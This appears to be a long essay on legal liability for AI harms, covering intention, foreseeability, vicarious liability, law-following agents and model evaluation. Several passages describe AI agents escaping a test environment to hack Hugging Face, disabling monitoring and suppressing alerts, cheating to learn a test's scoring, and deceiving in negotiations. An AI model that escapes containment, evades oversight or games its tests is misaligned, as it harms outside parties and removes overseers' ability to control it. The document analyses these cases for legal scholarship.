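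OpenAI said the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's database, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. The company said it had never intended to release the prototype involved and had since deactivated it. Hugging Face reported that the intrusion reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, data or software, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

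### Wrongs that require a guilty mind

A person who did the same would probably have committed a crime, since US federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Most serious crimes have a mental element of this sort, also called mens rea. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, ranks four kinds:

- purpose, which is wanting the result;
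- knowledge, which is being practically certain of it;
- recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk;
- negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

Some civil wrongs have a mental element too. An American politician who sues for libel has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

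Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, give the example of trading software that learns by itself to manipulate a market. No programmer intended this, the software's owner may not have known, and the software has no mind for a court to examine. If nobody was even reckless, there may be nobody to hold criminally liable for an act that would be a crime if a human trader did it. Scholars call this a responsibility gap.

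Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose assigning liability for AI harms without looking for a mental state in the program. They compare AI programs to agents that act for people and companies, create risks and have no intentions. Courts already have two ways to decide liability when they cannot tell what a defendant intended. They can ascribe an intention, as they do to people who injure others knowing that injury is substantially certain, or they can measure conduct against an objective standard, usually that of a reasonable person, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use both. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and the people who design, maintain and use it would have to take reasonable care, even for wrongs where a human defendant is liable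 only if reckless or worse.

This treats software more strictly than people, and the reason the law has mental elements justifies the difference. Publishers who feared liability for every honest mistake would say less, so the law accepts some false statements to protect free debate. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear liability, so this reason does not apply to it.

The risk of liability can make an AI developer overcautious. A company that is liable for careless falsehoods about politicians might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians altogether, and users would lose accurate information as well as false. Ayres and Balkin reply that American free-speech law generally protects speech to the same degree whether the right belongs to the speaker or the listener. That addresses the legal doctrine but does little to prevent overcaution. Their better answer is that they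 ask only for reasonable precautions, such as testing and filters, which a developer can take. In 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, in part because Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care.

A court applying an objective standard does not have to find intention, but it still has to decide what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

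### Treating AI conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think this approach abandons intention too soon, because legal intention has never simply meant a person's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court enforced a written agreement to sell a farm although the seller said he had signed it as a joke. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

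One proposal would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, but the developer, deployer or user would remain responsible. Courts would consider five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same system might meet the threshold in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Legal personhood, by contrast, would apply across the whole of the law and might bring rights with it. It would also make the system itself liable, even though it has no money to pay damages and cannot be punished.

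Two experiments were designed to show that current AI systems behave in ways that lead courts to infer purpose when people do the same. In one, an agent had to set up a small web server while the test environment repeatedly interfered, for example by removing necessary software or corrupting settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often under the harshest conditions, apparently because it could not patch its first plan and had to find a new one. In the other experiment, AI agents negotiated with each other and sometimes used deception, such as claiming constraints that did not exist.

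Persistence is weaker evidence of intention in an AI agent than in a person. If a burglar finds the door locked and tries the window, the court can rule out an accident. An agent's persistence shows only that it was pursuing its assigned task, which nobody doubts. Legal disputes will mostly concern harmful shortcuts and side effects, and the server experiment did not test whether an agent "intends" those. Opacity is an odd factor too, because being unable to explain why a system did something does not suggest that it acted on purpose. It may, however, be a reason to ease the claimant's burden of proof, as Gervais and Nay also suggest.

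The Hugging Face attack fits their factors better, since the agents chose the method themselves and adapted it over several days. But about 700 agents joined in and one refused because it judged the activity malicious, so a court would have to decide which agents' reasoning to attribute to OpenAI. If it chose the agents that knew they were exceeding their task, it would treat OpenAI as a deliberate hacker, although OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

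Gervais and Nay's account of recklessness avoids this problem because it depends on what the people in charge knew. A developer can be reckless without foreseeing the exact harm if it knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Refusing to test does not protect the developer, because the law treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. Gervais and Nay expect that as evidence of persistent and deceptive behaviour accumulates, companies will find it harder to claim that they did not know. They still want criminal law to be a last resort.

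### Who is able to foresee it

Rane is more concerned with who has the knowledge to foresee harm. People predict one another by imagining what others think and want, which works fairly well because they share a biology and much of their experience. The same habit misleads them about AI, because they take fluent language as a sign of human understanding. When Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. Rane concludes that the law should not expect ordinary users to foresee such behavior.

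As support, Rane cites *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in which the jury was unconvinced by Tesla's argument that the driver should have intervened. The verdict was more mixed than that, because the jury held Tesla liable but assigned it only a third of the responsibility and the driver the rest.

Developers cannot foresee AI conduct by instinct, but they can study it. Rane argues that they have little incentive to study it closely or to publish what they find. The remedy would be to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions carry a significant possibility of harm. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of a model's behaviour, having outsiders test it on a representative range of uses, and letting others check the data and code.

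Rane overstates the secrecy of the companies behind the main closed models by claiming that they publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI, for example, announced before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. But the Hugging Face case supports the point about incentives. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as OpenAI research which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. METR's investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

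A developer that publishes its tests gives future claimants evidence of what it knew. Rane's first presumption would offset this by putting developers that don't publish at a legal disadvantage too. The second presumption is too broad, because most of medicine and transport carries a significant possibility of harm, and going without a good system in those fields can also lead to deaths.

### When control and foresight weaken together

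Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that better information would be enough. They use "fluid agency" to mean behaviour that is partly random, changes as the user interacts with the system, and adapts to new settings. They argue that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, works as long as either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the uses and harms. For example, a user who has a chatbot draft a contract can check the draft and is responsible for its errors. The developer of a diagnostic tool with one narrow purpose can foresee most of what might go wrong.

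Newer systems can weaken both at once. A customer who cannot program has no way to spot security flaws in code that an AI system writes for them. After a long exchange, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular step came from the user or the system. A product sold for drafting contracts may produce financial forecasts that its developer never planned for. As a result, nobody may be liable, or the nearest person may take the blame for something they barely controlled. Mukherjee and Chang also fear that a company could profit from an AI system and escape liability because the harm did not result from a policy or an employee's intention. They would move to strict or no-fault liability, at least in some sectors.

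Their example of the last problem is a hiring system that gradually starts to discriminate. But they acknowledge that American employers are already liable for screening tools with discriminatory effects, even those built by another company, so the gap is smaller than their general argument implies.

The Hugging Face attack is also an easier case than their theory suggests. No customer was involved, and OpenAI chose the models, the tasks, the test network and the monitoring. It lost control of what individual agents did, but a negligence claim could rest on the conditions it had set. The argument is stronger where one company trains a model, another adapts it, and harm follows months of use by a customer. Each could then plausibly say that only someone else could have foreseen the harm.

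### How specific the foresight must be

All four positions depend on how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. Defendants have never had to foresee every detail to be liable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned a boy who had been playing there. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

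A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the English Court of Appeal decided the other way. A cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals and caused a reaction that nobody then knew about. The vat erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court held that the eruption was a different kind of accident.

The outcome can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. The July attack allows at least three descriptions.

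| Description of the harm | Could a careful developer have foreseen it? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does something that its testers did not want | Almost certainly | Nothing in particular |
| Agents in a hacking test break out and attack outside computers | Depends on what the developer knew or should have known by July | Stronger isolation, closer monitoring, fewer agents at once |
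| About 700 agents coordinate an attack on Hugging Face to learn how a test is scored | Very unlikely | Protecting that one target |

The middle description is the most useful because it is specific enough for a developer to act on. A properly sealed network protects every outside company, so the developer does not need to know which one the agents would attack. Under the first description, knowing that something might go wrong would be enough to make developers liable for almost any harm, and negligence would become liability without fault. Under the third, nearly all developers would escape liability, since the details of complex accidents are almost always surprising.

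The agents' motive is one such detail. OpenAI and Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. If these organizations disagreed about the motive even after the attack, no developer could have been expected to predict it. On either account the agents were trying to cheat, and researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may go on to do worse things.

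Numbers matter as well. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of trying to break out, the chance that at least one will try is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is about 86%. A developer could be right to trust any single agent and still have to expect an attempt somewhere in the run. Agents that can communicate are not independent, so one agent's attempt may also spread to hundreds of others.

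Proof that a developer could foresee errors in general helps a claimant less when only a specific precaution would have worked. A developer can know that medical chatbots make mistakes without knowing that its model will mishandle one rare combination of drugs. The claimant would have to show that reasonable testing would have found the error, or that some general safeguard, such as review by a pharmacist, would have caught it.

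### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but also says that the models "do not behave predictably". The two claims are consistent if OpenAI could foresee attacks of this kind but not predict what particular agents would do.

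The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court had ruled on them when it filed the complaint. The most important one for foreseeability is that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. METR's report confirms some precursor activity, but the state would still have to prove what OpenAI's staff saw or should have seen. The state also relies on more than 80 losses of control during testing, but only those before the attack can show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

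One of the outside investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise is some evidence against the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The evidence is weaker if the investigator was surprised by the attack's scale and coordination, because a developer could have failed to imagine those and still have had good reason to seal the network.

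The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Under these claims, the state does not have to establish the four steps of a negligence claim for Hugging Face or show that the company's losses are of a kind that negligence law compensates. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without deciding whether the attack was foreseeable, so even a clear win for California might settle little about negligence.

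OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If other labs took the same precautions, OpenAI could argue in a negligence case that it was as careful as its industry, which courts treat as evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. But the reply could also hurt OpenAI, because a reasonable developer would have known about the problem if every major lab had identified it before July.

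## Treating an AI system as an employee or agent

If a company's driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making a delivery, the cyclist can sue the company without showing that it hired, trained or supervised the driver badly. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another commits on its behalf. The cyclist must show that the driver worked for the company, committed a legal wrong, and did so within the scope of the job. The case mostly does not depend on what the company itself could have foreseen, which is the main difficulty in a negligence claim.

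In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship in a floating dry dock and turned some wheels on the dock wall. The dock flooded and partly sank. An American appeals court held the government liable, even though nobody would have predicted what he did. Sailors come and go at all hours, sometimes drunk, and the court thought some damage from them was a normal risk of having a ship there.

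Like a large employer, a company that runs thousands of AI agents can expect some of them to misbehave without knowing how. If the law treated the agents as staff, the company would pay for the harm whether or not anyone had predicted it. That makes vicarious liability the most promising of the human analogies for surprising conduct. The law has not always required the actor to be a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites Roman slaves, who had no legal personality but could do business for their masters. A creditor could sue the master for the full debt if the master had ordered the deal, and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

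### Whose worker is it?

An employee usually has one employer, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, identifies four parties that steer a typical AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it and write its standing instructions, a third may add its own prompts and tools, and the user supplies the task.

The paper tries several ways of applying agency law, in which an agent acts for another person, the principal, to these parties. A traveller who books a flight through an airline's AI system is dealing with the airline's representative, however helpful the system seems. If a new author signs with a literary agency that uses AI to pitch books to publishers, the agency is the author's legal agent. The software cannot be the agency's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests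 above the agency's. The software has no assets to cover that liability, and the agency's instructions override the author's. The paper concludes that the agency must take full responsibility for what the software does.

A vicarious liability claim can succeed even when two firms share control of the worker. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate on loan from one firm to another crawled through some ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The English Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable because both were entitled to control how he worked. A court could treat an AI model's developer and deployer the same way, although their control is of a different kind. Both firms in *Viasystems* had someone on the spot who could have told the man to stop, whereas a developer influences a model's behaviour months in advance and a deployer mostly decides what the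 model has access to.

The user is less convincing as an employer. Mukherjee and Chang imagine someone who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system then creates other agents that copy protected data on a large scale. In American copyright law, vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise the infringement, which this user may well lack.

In 2024 a federal court in California declined to dismiss a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the ruling in discussing who is responsible for an automated agent's conduct. The case does not raise the hardest question about treating an AI system as an agent, because the supposed agent is a company, a legal person that can be sued and can pay.

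### What counts as part of the job

Employers are not liable for everything their workers do. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had a grudge against the company and, to harm it, posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. American courts likewise tend to ask whether the worker was acting at least partly for the employer's benefit.

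A worker who breaks the employer's rules can still be acting within the job. In 1862 an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who had blocked a rival's bus. The company had forbidden this, but the court held it liable because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the bus driver's conduct than the auditor's, since the agents went beyond their tasks to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

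The test of motive is meant to separate people's work from their private lives. An AI system has no private life, so applying the test literally would put almost everything the system does within the scope of its job. A court would then need another limit, at least for cases where an outsider has hijacked the system.

A general-purpose model does not come with a job description, which would be the obvious way to define the limits of its job. A hospital receptionist who recommends an operation has plainly gone beyond the job, but the model behind a hospital's chatbot can discuss operations, tax and car repairs equally readily unless someone restricts it. If deployers could limit their liability with a written statement of purpose, they would write narrow statements and still grant broad access. It would be safer to define the job by the accounts, tools and spending power that the deployer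 actually gave the system.

Contracts raise the separate question of whether the agent had authority to make them. A principal may grant authority expressly, or its conduct may lead an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has it. In 2023 a customer persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new SUV for one dollar, but he could hardly have believed that the dealer had authorised the price. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has much better reason to rely on the answer. The law is uncertain enough that Anthropic, according to Blycha and colleagues, warned investors before its stock-market listing that it was unclear when an AI agent's actions would bind the user or the company deploying it.

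### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Vicarious liability extends a worker's liability to the employer. If a delivery driver was careful and a cyclist swerved into the van, the driver committed no wrong and the employer is not vicariously liable. An AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so there is no liability to extend to the company using it.

For that reason, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind the courts but will probably influence them. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a worker who uses AI carelessly. *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de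 Reya, adds that some duties cannot be delegated, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm its AI causes, even if it was not negligent in using the AI.

When a clerk's careless mistake injures someone, the company is automatically liable. If the company replaces the clerk with software that makes the same mistake, then outside those special relationships the injured person has to prove that the company itself was careless. This gives companies a legal incentive to automate whether or not the software is safer. A legislature could remove that incentive by making a business liable for its AI system whenever it would have been liable for an employee who did the same thing.

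Courts could apply that rule fairly easily to carelessness by comparing the system's conduct with a competent clerk's, but it would be harder to apply to fraud and other wrongs that require a state of mind. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts instead use observable features of the system as proxies: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. These features would be evidence about the people who built and used the system. But a model may have predicted some harm during a task without anyone at the company knowing, so its predictions seem weak evidence of what those people knew.

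California and New York take a different approach in their laws on the most advanced models. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This comparison works reasonably well for describing dangers that developers should plan for. As a test of liability, it would reintroduce the mental element, because a person who moves money out of the wrong account may be a thief or may have misread a number.

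### What the courts have done

Courts have usually connected automated conduct to its operator without treating the software as an employee. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered automated trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, which left the exchange short of orders. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers could not cover their loans, and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.

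The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there was too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no human on either side had known about the trades as they happened. Both firms' programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority held that in such a case what matters is what the programmer knew, from the time of writing the program until the contract is made. B2C2's programmer had added the fallback price to keep the software running, and the court accepted that he had not meant to exploit anyone's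 mistake. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any human trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did when it looked at the trades the next morning. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

The majority's rule fits learned systems poorly because no programmer chooses the price that a trained model will quote. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but he left open whose state of mind counts when such a system makes a contract with no human involved. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up that question. The majority also counted what the person running the program learns before the contract is made, and this part of its reasoning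 does apply to learned systems. A deployer who discovers that its model is profiting from other people's errors, and leaves it running to take advantage of them, could not claim ignorance.

In a much smaller dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission", as Sookman (2024) reports in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an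 AI chatbot*. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website instead of relying on that rule, and found, as the law firm Lerners explains, that Air Canada itself had made a negligent misrepresentation. *Moffatt* is therefore a negligence case, although people often cite it as if it had made companies automatically liable for their chatbots. An airline whose chatbot gave a wrong answer despite thorough testing might have a better defence.

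### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California law has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a claim by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, cites Moffatt's case as an attempt at this defence and reports no case in which it had worked.

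The technology trade group TechNet and California's Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system. The enacted text, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, meets that objection by allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

As a result, the law changes less than its supporters suggest when they talk about accountability. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that no careful developer would have expected them to act that way, which would have much the same effect when the conduct is surprising. California did not adopt vicarious liability, which would have removed that argument too.

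### Whose conduct a sanction changes

Vicarious liability works partly because employers can influence how their workers behave. They can check references, rely on some loyalty, dismiss people who cause trouble and, in principle, recover from them any damages the employer has paid. Workers also have their own reasons to behave, since they can lose their jobs, savings or liberty.

These controls have only rough counterparts for AI. A reference describes the person who will turn up for work, but a model can behave differently after an update. An AI system's loyalty is divided because it has to balance the instructions of everyone who steers it. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that undivided loyalty to the user would be dangerous anyway, since the system would then carry out illegal orders. A deployer can dismiss a model by switching it off, but this does not correct copies in use elsewhere,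 and the model has no savings or liberty to lose through fines or imprisonment.

According to Blycha and colleagues, AI agents lack the feedback loop in which an adult learns the law, acts, suffers the consequences and adjusts. For a small child, a parent takes over part of this loop and can keep up with what the child does. The consequences of an AI agent's actions fall on a person who was not watching and could not have checked every action because the agent works too fast. Blycha and colleagues propose a public register of agents and software that checks each action against machine-readable legal terms before it takes effect. Simulations to test the idea are under way.

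Their account is accurate about the model but omits too much about the people around it. A developer can retrain a model on its failures and correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with a workforce, but whether the developer does this depends on who pays for the failures.

| Who pays for the harm | What that party could change |
|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Training data and methods; whether to release or withdraw the model |
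| Company that hosts it | Standing instructions, monitoring, customers' access |
| Business that deploys it | Tools and accounts it can use; which actions need approval |
| User | The task and how closely to check the result |

An injured customer will usually sue the deploying business, which can restrict the model but cannot retrain it. The business's contract with the developer may limit what it can recover. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay $100,000 a year for one model's mistakes, and the developer could halve these losses by spending $5 million on retraining. The retraining would save the businesses $50 million a year. But if the contracts cap each business's claim at $2,000, the developer owes at most $2 million and has no legal reason to spend the $5 million, though it may do so anyway to keep its customers.

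Contracts between companies do not bind outsiders, who can sue the developer directly if they have a claim. Anthropic told investors that it might face claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

### Agents that obey the law themselves

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) begins with areas where liability works badly, including government, where immunity rules often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but an AI agent built only to be loyal would carry it out. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen".

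O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those on people, and require that agents be designed to comply, especially in high-stakes settings. An agent would serve its principal only within the law. Earlier writers mostly imagined engineers translating a few statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and court decisions, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They present the proposal as a complement to vicarious liability. It might even fill a gap in English law, since an agent that breached its own duty would have committed a wrong for which someone else could be liable, though this would probably require legislation.

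One objection is that many laws depend on human traits. Self-defence depends on what a person believed, and fraud on whether the person knew a statement was false. This is a serious problem for a court judging an agent afterwards, though Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would help. It matters less when an agent is deciding what to do next, because even without a theory of its own mind, the agent can consider whether a person who knowingly did the same thing would be breaking the law. The answer is usually clear for an act such as breaking into a company's database.

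Human law was not written for AI agents, and Kolt warns that very capable ones might easily get around it, a problem that would grow with their abilities. People leave many loopholes unused because exploiting them takes too much time or expertise, but neither would hold back such an agent. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write and interpret the law, so they would be obeying rules they had partly shaped.

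The most pressing doubt is whether obedience learned in training would last. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents recognised limits but did not respect them. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that narrow training by a deployer could also weaken a model's obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues do not assume that agents will obey the law by default, so they want the law to require it, but a legal requirement cannot make a training method reliable.

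A duty to build law-abiding agents would prevent some harm even if the agents obeyed the law unreliably, and it would give developers something definite to test. Someone would also have to pay when an agent broke the law. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the requirement with an agent that obeyed the law in its tests, and would have little financial reason to find out how it behaved afterwards.

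## Exams and licences as proof of competence

Passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, in people or in AI systems. States still license doctors, pilots and electricians largely on the basis of exams, and AI models now pass medical licensing exams easily. Whether regulators should give those results any weight depends on why the exams work for people.

### Why a short exam works for people

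People misunderstand things in only a few ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. Every haiku that person writes will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to see only one to find the mistake.

The argument also has a formal version. Let f be a rule that labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct rule, and F_h the set of rules that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

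f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S ⇒ f = f*

A person who answers every question in S correctly understands the concept. A short exam is enough because F_h is small. But if a model can hold rules outside F_h, it may answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions wrong.

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. The theory behind standardised tests assumes that the chance of a right answer rises with the candidate's ability and falls with the difficulty of the question, so examiners can skip most of the easy questions.

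Much of what patients rely on never appears in a medical exam, because the exam only has to cover what varies among candidates who already have a lot in common. No board checks whether candidates can count tablets or will notice that the patient is a child, since anyone who got through medical school can do both. Candidates have also spent years working under supervision. And doctors who can lose their licence, and their livelihood with it, have a reason to refer cases that are too difficult for them.

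### What people infer from a model's answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

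Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to change their estimates, so Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages and used the earlier answers to pick pairs that were more likely to have an effect. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. A small language model trained on these judgements could predict fairly well when people would change their estimates. It also predicted more frequent changes after a wrong answer than after a right one.

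The next step was to compare these predicted beliefs with the real performance of eight models. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be the probability of success that people would give it. The score for each question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A high α puts more weight on recognising the questions that the model will get wrong. It represents a cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 99. Vafa and colleagues then rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1.

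| Model | User relies on it above 50% | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. It answered more questions correctly, but its good answers made people too confident in it on the questions it got wrong.

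The reversal is small. At the strictest threshold, only 0.013 separated GPT-4 from Alpaca, a far weaker model, in a comparison using 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs. At the 90% threshold, GPT-4 was still ahead. The experiment is better evidence that people generalise consistently than that stronger models are more dangerous in practice.

The argument does not depend on these numbers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They see the second solve advanced problems and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, the second model is wrong a third of the time, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

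Other experiments with different designs have found the same habit. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics questions. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. Participants still expected it to do worse on questions that people find hard, although less strongly than they did for a human.

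In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between an AI system and a person. The AI system succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy questions and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI system only for the hard questions. When the AI system had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

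Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a generally accurate parenting chatbot. Parents who saw mistakes that no person would make were less willing to try the chatbot (39%) than parents who saw equally useless but more natural mistakes (49%).

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI system whose accuracy differed by task. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the system began the next with three to four points more, even though the tasks had little in common. Neither this experiment nor Dreyfuss and Raux's repeats the survey by Vafa and colleagues on current models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. But members of licensing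 boards may well make the same inference when a model outscores most human candidates.

### Right once and right every time

Models have improved greatly since those experiments. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

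The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the same five averaged 86%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
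| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

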